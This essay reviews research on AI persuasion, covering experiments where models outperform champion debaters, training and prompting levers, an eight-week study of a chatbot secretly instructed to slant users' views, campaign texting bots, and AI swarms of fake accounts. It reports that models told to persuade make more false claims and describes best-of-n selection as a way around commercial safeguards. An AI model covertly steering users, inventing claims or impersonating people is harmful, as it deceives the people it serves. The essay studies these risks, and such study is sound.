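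The researchers gave the humans strong reasons to do well. Some persuaders were ordinary members of the survey panel, and others were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which ten issues to argue, and every other group had to use the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

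In each expert group, the most persuasive person won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation. This bonus averaged about £8.50 for the debaters and would have averaged £15 for someone as persuasive as the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
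| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI side, made up of six models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat every human group. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the first two experiments. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue.

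For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to study the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it. Their own improvement of about 1 point could be due to chance.

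### Speed and length

The debaters took around 95 seconds to write each message, which averaged about 54 words. The AI averaged 294 words and began to reply in under a second. To see how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each message and write about 51 words.

Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

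new target = (51 − share of conversations completed × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of conversations completed)

For instance, a model that averaged 60 words in the first half of its conversations would have a target of 42 words for the second half.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, though the true difference could plausibly be up to about 1.7 points either way. At full speed, the same models did 4.2 points better. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say in the time available, and that its individual messages are about as good as a champion debater's.

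The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage over humans. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well it understood them.

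This explanation is incomplete. Judging by the coaching figures, debaters made only four or five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they matched a slowed AI that made 12. Either each extra claim adds less than the one before, or the debaters made better use of theirs. The experiment also can't separate the effects of speed and length, because it limited both at once. The researchers don't know why more claims help. A long list may include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

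The rules added to the AI's lead because nobody could paste text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster than they were. But the AI would not have to wait 92 seconds in a real text conversation, so its speed is an advantage even if it shows no special insight into people.

### Donations, and what was left months later

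The fourth experiment involved money, because people lose nothing by changing a number on a survey. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what donations achieve.

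The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Linch, the Forethought writer, argues that the researchers substantially overstate this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. People may also give away a bonus more readily when they have only just received it. The experiment shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers, but not that the AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

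In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

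Nazi schooling had measurable effects for half a century, so one conversation is a poor substitute for indoctrination. A movement would need repeated conversations, and the experiments did not test whether their effects accumulate.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier study by an overlapping team explains why the researchers told the AI to supply information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political positions. It varied the models' size, their instructions, and the further training that shapes how a model behaves after its initial training on a huge amount of text. Another AI with web access checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

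| What changed | Added effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 | Higher, among models with the same further training |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| A second AI chose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
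| Further training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly zero | 4.9 points higher |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 16 points lower for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

A model's size mattered less than its training. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than the gain from OpenAI's update of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of that model also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

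The instructions mattered too. The average effect was 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 points when they told them to use facts and evidence. Some techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. They included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which doorstep campaigners listen at length and swap personal experiences.

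The second AI, which chose among draft replies, is the most worrying of these methods for anyone concerned about small movements. It raised the persuasive effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people promoting radical political or religious ideologies could use this method to avoid the safeguards on commercial models. They would first need good data, though. The second AI learned from more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved. The AI Security Institute does not release most of the transcripts from the debater experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

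### Why the most persuasive versions were less accurate

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not. But only 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims met that standard when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments.

The false claims were probably a side effect of whatever made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use invented information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and adds doubtful ones.

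Listeners did little to discourage false claims. In the debater experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

Persuasiveness and accuracy tend to trade off, but developers can avoid this. Among models with the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, and training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness. Debunking was also almost as effective when the model was required to be truthful. Developers can probably build a chatbot that is both honest and persuasive, but those who measure only persuasion are likely to get more false claims, even if they don't intend to.

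### What personal data added

Many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), most scholars accept that tailoring messages to individuals works, although some doubt that people differ enough in how they respond for it to help. The paper's own experiments, with about 300 people in each comparison, are among those most often cited as evidence of this danger. In short debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had some personal information about the person it was debating.

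The much larger British study found that personalization helped slightly. Its researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, politics and other details. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader's characteristics were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

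Every AI in the British study could respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.4 points measure only what a file of personal details adds to that. Someone who says they oppose a new railway because of the cost has already told the AI what to address, and knowing their age may not help much more. The result is consistent with the debunking experiments, in which answers to a person's own reasons worked far better than a fact sheet.

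The result is less reassuring about an assistant that someone has used for years, because a long record of private conversations contains much more than a few survey answers. It might reveal whom the person trusts or when they feel lonely. The study could not test how useful that information would be.

### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test than single policies, because many voters have already chosen a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In each country, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two main candidates, then compared the two groups.

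| Country | Candidates | Participants | Gap between the two groups (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris and Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canada | Carney and Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | About 2,100 | 9.9 |

These figures are the difference between people whom two chatbots had pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of either chatbot alone was smaller. If both were equally persuasive, each moved Canadians by about 5 points. The debater experiments measured their 12.9 points against a neutral conversation, so the figures are not directly comparable.

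The American effect was larger among people who disagreed with the AI. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertising. David Rand, who worked on this study and DebunkBot, told Scientific American that the overall American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts.

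Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, which may explain why a few more facts changed so little. The researchers also tested conversations about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, which most people had probably thought about much less. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to an AI supporting the proposal ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those who talked to one opposing it.

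Facts mattered here too. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the groups fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Removing personalisation reduced the Polish gap only from 9.9 to about 8.4 points, which could be due to chance.

Some people changed their voting plans. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the AI supporting him. In the United States, the equivalent difference for Harris was 3.1 points. These figures measure intentions rather than votes, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. In a real campaign, they could have ended the chat or listened to the other side.

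In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that about a third of the effect remained after a month. They also report that in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suspect the cause is imbalances in what the models "know". An instruction to be accurate may therefore work better on some topics than on others.

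### The reviews that found a tie

Reviews of earlier experiments found no advantage for AI. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments and found that AI was about as persuasive as people, but many of the experiments involved older technology such as virtual assistants. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models, combining 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is negligible and could easily be due to chance.

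The studies behind that average differ widely, and there are good reasons to give it less weight than the debater experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, many of them under 200 words. A short message leaves little room for an AI to say more than a human, so these tests resemble the one in which the AI tied with debaters at human speed. Hölbling and colleagues found that the choice of model, the format and the subject together accounted for most of the differences between studies, though 12 estimates are too few to separate their effects.

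### Is "superhuman persuasion" the right name?

People use words like "superpersuasive" for very different achievements. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that won 85% of 20 simulated debates against human-written material. Five experienced debate coaches also preferred its arguments. But another AI judged the simulated debates, and nobody measured whether any listeners changed their minds.

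The debater experiments justify the narrower claim that AI is superhuman at persuading a stranger about a set topic in a short text conversation. It beat world champions who had picked the issues and prepared for weeks. It wins by producing more arguments than a person can type, but an advantage in speed still counts, as it does when a calculator beats people at arithmetic.

Linch's lower estimate, from October 2026, covers persuasion in the broad sense and puts AI between the ordinary person and the ordinary professional. The scale has two higher levels, one for the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation, and one for anything clearly better than them. Linch would expect to see more of AI's influence in the world if it were as persuasive as a good professional at everything from selling to diplomacy. But Linch also sees a case for a higher estimate, because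 ethical and practical limits stop researchers from getting the most out of the models.

An AI's influence in the world is an imperfect measure of its skill at persuasion. Influence also depends on how many people use the AI to persuade others and how many of those others pay attention, so a brilliant persuader with no audience would look weak. Linch, however, counts winning an audience as part of persuasion, and most propagandists would agree. "Superhuman text persuasion" accurately describes what the experiments measured. Dropping "text" suggests abilities that nobody has yet shown AI to have, such as founding a movement or holding one together.

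The AI's reputation can reduce its advantage even in text. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested conversations in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, and found it less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In the debater experiments, participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI.

### Voice, friendship and faith

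The experiments left out most of what made the Unification Church's workshops effective. All the conversations were in writing, so the human persuaders could not use a warm voice or a commanding presence. The researchers cite studies in which video added little to political messages, but those studies tested short messages and conversations, and their findings may not apply to a charismatic preacher in a crowded hall.

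The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Friends and relatives may be harder for an AI to beat, because people trust them and have reasons to keep them happy. Barker and Galanter both found that personal ties influenced who joined the church. An AI could try to build such ties over months, but that is a different skill from winning an argument in 14 minutes. The experiments didn't include groups either, where someone who changes their mind has to face the other members.

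The ten topics were British policy issues, on which an AI can find plenty of facts. Religious doctrine might give it fewer, but an AI could produce historical parallels like the Unification Church's faster than any missionary. If listeners respond to the number of claims and rarely check them, an AI might be good at promoting a doctrine built on such parallels. None of these experiments asked anyone to adopt or give up a faith.

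## Hidden persuasion in everyday use, election campaigns and influence operations

The people who talked to the debating AI read its messages because researchers paid them to. Outside a study, anyone who wants to persuade people with AI first has to get them to read its messages. A company could tell its chatbot to slip arguments into conversations about other things. A campaign can text strangers and hope they reply, and a government can run fake accounts on social media.

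### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an everyday assistant has a political aim its users don't know about. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled.

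For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do small tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

- Hidden persuasion (1,422 people): the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
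- Overt persuasion (632 people): they used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in the final survey in which an AI plainly argued against their view.
- Control (1,106 people): they used the ordinary chatbot, then chatted about autumn in the final survey.

The model's hidden instruction was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation was about a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation and had to leave the subject out if no natural opening came. A second AI checked whether each mention sounded forced, and the platform deleted forced closing paragraphs before anyone saw them. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

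### How seldom the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden group to see at least one mention of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had, so they made two changes to the platform for all three groups. On 9 September they put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest, and a week later they added suggested questions about economic and financial topics to the home page. By the end, 60% of the hidden group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

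Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or a little over two conversations per person. Some of those mentions were not really arguments. When the model was supposed to oppose basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubt. Only 44% of the group ever received a message that argued for the side the researchers had assigned.

Most political subjects would have offered even fewer opportunities for hidden persuasion. Abortion accounted for 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration for 0.3% and the war in Iran for 0.7%. Economic problems accounted for 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work for 4.5%.

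### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Measure | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |
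| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift in the imagined vote could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no clear effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

Velez and colleagues stress that persuasive conversations rarely happen in ordinary use. Their own figures suggest that rarity is the smaller part of the explanation. The average effect across a group depends on two things:

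average effect = reach × effect on each person reached

Across the whole hidden group, 44% received at least one argument for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the share was about 51 percentage points higher in the hidden group than in the other two groups. If everyone who received an argument had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the average effect in the survey would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is five times what the researchers found. They estimate that people who received an argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. So limited reach halved the effect, and the weakness of the arguments reduced it by a further factor of five.

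That weakness is consistent with earlier experiments, which found that AI persuades by supplying many facts and answering objections. A sentence or two in a chat about a household budget does neither. People whose earlier conversations contained the most openings later received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

The comparison also favors the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while a participant's last hidden argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. The hidden effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. These people were not a random sample, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades. The overt effect would probably have faded too, as it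 did in the debater experiments. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

### Was the test too gentle?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could not achieve much by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. To have real influence, it would need to argue openly, which regulators and customers would notice.

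The choice of basic income as the issue supports them on elections. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so opinions on it should be easier to move than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate. But the choice is less reassuring about the promotion of a whole ideology or religion. Someone who wanted a chatbot to favour a religious outlook could find openings in conversations about grief, marriage or illness as well as money. The researchers point out that a slant across many subjects would also give outsiders more chances to catch it, for example by sending a chatbot the same questions every month and comparing the answers.

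The limit on how often the AI could speak up is a more serious problem for their conclusion. The researchers deliberately kept the persuasion mild, at one or two sentences per conversation, to avoid suspicion. They also did not train the models to persuade, although such training had increased the effect in earlier experiments. A chatbot could slant its answers by citing sources from one side or leaving out inconvenient facts, without appearing to argue for anything.

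A pushier chatbot might lose customers, though the evidence is modest. People in the hidden group were about 0.11 standard deviations less willing than the control group to recommend the platform or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. They had also agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so ordinary users might be slower to notice the persuasion.

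An earlier test on the same platform gives more cause for concern. In July the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue to about half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the rest a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. Those who talked to the one-sided version shifted towards its position by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of hidden persuasion about basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the end of September it was 0.03 and could have been chance. The researchers did not preregister this test, but it suggests that a chatbot with a secret aim can persuade people who are already discussing the subject, and that passing remarks are a weaker method.

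The study lasted eight weeks, but someone might use an assistant for years. At the study's rate, they would see about 15 mentions a year. The effect didn't grow over the eight weeks, which is a reason to doubt that it would build up over years, but participants saw too few mentions to be sure. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

### Voters who raise the subject themselves

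Some people ask chatbots about politics on their own initiative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who could not decide whom to support for mayor of Los Angeles. She asked Claude, which sent her links to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. A chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade her would have had ample opportunity to do so, as in the social media test.

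Requests for voting advice make up a very small share of chatbot use. In Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, policy and social issues in the broadest sense made up 5.75%. Chatbots' reach is also limited by how many people use them. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by CyberScoop, about half of American adults said they had ever used a chatbot, and a quarter said they used one daily.

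Voters who ask chatbots about elections may get poor answers even if nobody is trying to steer them. CyberScoop also describes a study in which chatbots linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time. One of its interviewees complained that chatbots name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out other candidates. Campaigns have begun to adapt. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that recommended campaigns explain their candidates' positions more clearly online and noted that chatbots often cite old YouTube interviews. A campaign can therefore influence a chatbot's answers without controlling its instructions.

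### Chatbots that text voters

Most campaigns have to contact voters themselves, and in the 2026 American midterms some used chatbots to hold text conversations with them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, decided to use the chatbots even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

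Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person usually writes and sends a campaign's first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company promises an answer within 30 seconds in any language. The software also records what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a virtual assistant is writing. The companies told Javaid that their clients prefer not to talk about using AI, partly because they don't know how the public will react.

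Few voters reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a reply rate of 1.7% for one campaign. Wisconsin Public Radio and the trade publication CMOtech report similar figures.

| Campaign or company | Texts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Group supporting a candidate in a Wisconsin court election | Sent to over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 people (about 0.9%) |
| Vector Political, a texting company | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
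| Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | 1.7% |
| Washington-focused campaign using aKillion's software | Nearly 71,000 | 2% |

All these figures come from campaigns or from companies that sell the service, so they are unlikely to be too low. A partner at Vector Political also told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, which fits his other numbers only if each person received several texts.

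The formula shows what such reply rates do to a large effect. Suppose that everyone who replied moved as far as people in the overt conversation about basic income:

1.7% × 21 percentage points = about 0.36 percentage points

If a million voters received a text, 17,000 would reply and about 3,600 would change sides. These figures are only illustrative because the reply rate comes from an election campaign, while the 21-point shift comes from paid participants discussing a policy that few of them felt strongly about.

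The true figure for a campaign is probably much lower. The Vector Political partner said that only 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. If only 15% of repliers have a real conversation, the average effect falls to about 0.05 points. People's views of candidates are also harder to change than their views of basic income. Scientific American reports a shift of a couple of points for the 2024 presidential race. If only the 1.7% who reply shift by that much, the average across everyone contacted is about 0.03 points on a 100-point scale.

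### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli argues in an essay that AI persuasion works in studies but not outside them. Much of his evidence comes from the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had changed minds, the polls should have partly missed a late swing, and Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, Republicans lost badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

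The inference is weak, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The total spent on AI-generated ads was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on them in 2024, but it was less than 3% of all ad spending for the 2026 elections, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). The same analysis found that 93% of Senate ad spending in Georgia and 84% in North Carolina favoured the Democrats in the last two weeks it covered. Even if AI ads worked twice as well as ordinary ones, nobody could isolate their effect from results like these.

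The timing is a problem too. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had already counted at least 164 AI ads by 4 September. Voters who changed their minds then would have told pollsters so in October, and the final polls would have included the effect. And nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads.

The ads are also a poor test of the ability the debater experiments measured. AI makes a video ad cheaper to produce, but a voter still watches it for only a few seconds and gets no answer to any objections. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, considered it unclear whether such ads would bring out voters. The midterms rule out an AI advantage so large that it overwhelms everything else in an election. To detect anything smaller, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters receive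 its AI messages and compare how the two groups vote.

The AI-made ads may have deceived people whether or not they won votes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that found more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI.

### Fake accounts and AI swarms

Covert influence operations are campaigns by governments or hired firms that hide who is behind them. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, which covered five of them. OpenAI rated each one's spread on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's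 mind.

These examples show that easily produced text alone doesn't attract an audience. But OpenAI's report dates from May 2024, well before the models that beat champion debaters. It also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one would presumably be harder to catch. Operators can avoid the company's monitoring by running an open model on their own computers. Tadepalli's impression that bots on social media persuade nobody is even weaker evidence, because people fooled by a fake account would think they had been talking to a person.

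*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, warns that a more capable kind of influence operation is coming, in which large numbers of AI-run accounts work together with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text repeatedly, which made them easy to spot. In a swarm, each account could keep a consistent personality, remember earlier exchanges, join an online community and adjust to how its members react.

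Such a swarm might influence people without winning arguments, because people judge what is normal or acceptable partly by what others around them seem to think. A few hundred invented neighbours who agree with one another could make a fringe opinion look common. The accounts would also get round some of the limits on reach by appearing where people already spend time. The eight-week experiment did not test this, because each participant talked to one assistant that was openly a machine.

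The article is a warning and does not measure how well swarms work. Mercier's work on vigilance gives a reason to doubt that they would persuade people, since a swarm's accounts would begin as strangers with nobody to vouch for them. But over time they might stop seeming like strangers. The Unification Church won members through warm company as much as through doctrine. A lonely person could in principle find similar company in a group chat where every other member is an AI, though nobody has yet shown that this would work.

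### What cheaper conversation changes

AI reduces the cost of talking to people far more than the cost of finding people who will talk. Vector Political's texts led to about 25,000 conversations. If each had taken a human canvasser 14 minutes, the typical length in the debater experiments, the work would have taken nearly 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time employee. A chatbot does it for very little money. But the campaign still had to send 2.5 million texts, and about 99 in 100 didn't start a conversation. This helps to explain why AI has made persuading a voter only moderately cheaper overall. Simon considers being persuasive "easy" compared with getting people's attention.

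Low costs can matter even when each message has little effect. Most campaigns would not pay three years of wages for a shift of 0.05 points, but they might pay a small software bill. A movement too small to employ canvassers could afford software that talks to everyone who replies, in their own language. A covert operation could employ fewer people, leaving fewer who might expose it.

Campaigns can also try out far more messages and keep the ones that seem to work. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns that test adverts on simulated voters, which is faster and cheaper than polling real ones. Simulated voters may not react as real ones do, however.

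Lower costs also work against the persuader. If every campaign can afford to text every voter, voters will receive more texts and answer fewer. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them, and that the best use of AI is not to "rescue channels that people already hate". A woman in Cleveland who received up to five texts a day said she had no way of knowing who was behind an AI that claimed to give her good information. Rivals can also buy the same tools, so some of the remaining effect will cancel out.

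### Debunking needs willing listeners too

The formula also applies to a chatbot that tells the truth. In a recent experiment, a debunking conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 points. If a public health agency texted every believer and 1.7% of them replied, average belief would fall by about 0.2 points.

Waiting for people to visit a website would do even less. DebunkBot's site had about 30,000 early visitors, roughly one for every 9,000 adults in the United States. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news show that people may not use even a good tool.

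Debunkers may have a harder time than persuaders, because people rarely look for evidence against what they believe. But people sometimes raise the subject themselves. When someone asks an ordinary assistant whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft, an accurate answer reaches them without extra effort. The same assistant could just as easily give a false answer if its operator wanted it to.

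Low reach protects people only while they are free to ignore the message. Velez and colleagues reassure readers on the grounds that a chatbot "cannot force users into overt persuasion". That is true of a commercial assistant whose users can switch to another. But a government can put a chatbot in every classroom, and a closed movement can require its members to talk to one every evening, which would bring reach close to 100%. A school could also use a debunking chatbot to make sure every pupil hears the evidence, but whoever next took charge of the school could have the chatbot teach a doctrine instead.

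## Grok and the question of who controls the assistant

A school that gives every pupil a chatbot decides what the chatbot teaches, and the companies that make ordinary assistants have the same power over far more people. The best-documented example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network, and in 2025 xAI repeatedly changed how Grok handled politics. Some writers nevertheless expect chatbots to weaken propaganda even when their owners have strong political views.

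### Why chatbots might bring people closer together

Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that some communication technologies split people's sense of reality while others unify it. Printing split it in 16th-century Europe because it let Protestants spread their ideas and let scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. American television news unified it. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions turned on at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts, and all three relied heavily on official sources. Social media splits it again by selecting different material for each user.

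Matthews thinks chatbots will have a unifying effect. Companies train them on much the same text, and a model answers everyone in roughly the same way until a user adds personal context. His example is an argument on X in January 2026, after an American immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and it answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservative readers. Matthews says other companies' models gave similar answers. He is not fully confident in his theory, mainly because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

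The philosopher Dan Williams developed the argument in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 2026). He calls language models "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). According to Hvylya's *Anti-social media*, Williams thinks social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to widely held views that elites did not share, and by making it easier to organise around them. If chatbots have the opposite effect, movements that reject expert opinion should find it harder to grow.

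Williams also points to commercial incentives, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*. A social network can profit from a false post that holds people's attention, but a company that sells an assistant for work loses customers if its answers are unreliable. Williams adds that a chatbot can patiently explain the expert view to one person at a time and tailor the explanation to them, which few experts have time to do. The debunking experiments support the point about tailored explanation.

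Some evidence supports the rest of the argument. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists, using the panel's 45,983 responses to 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the panel, but did worse where the economists disagreed among themselves. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people in Britain learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the web.

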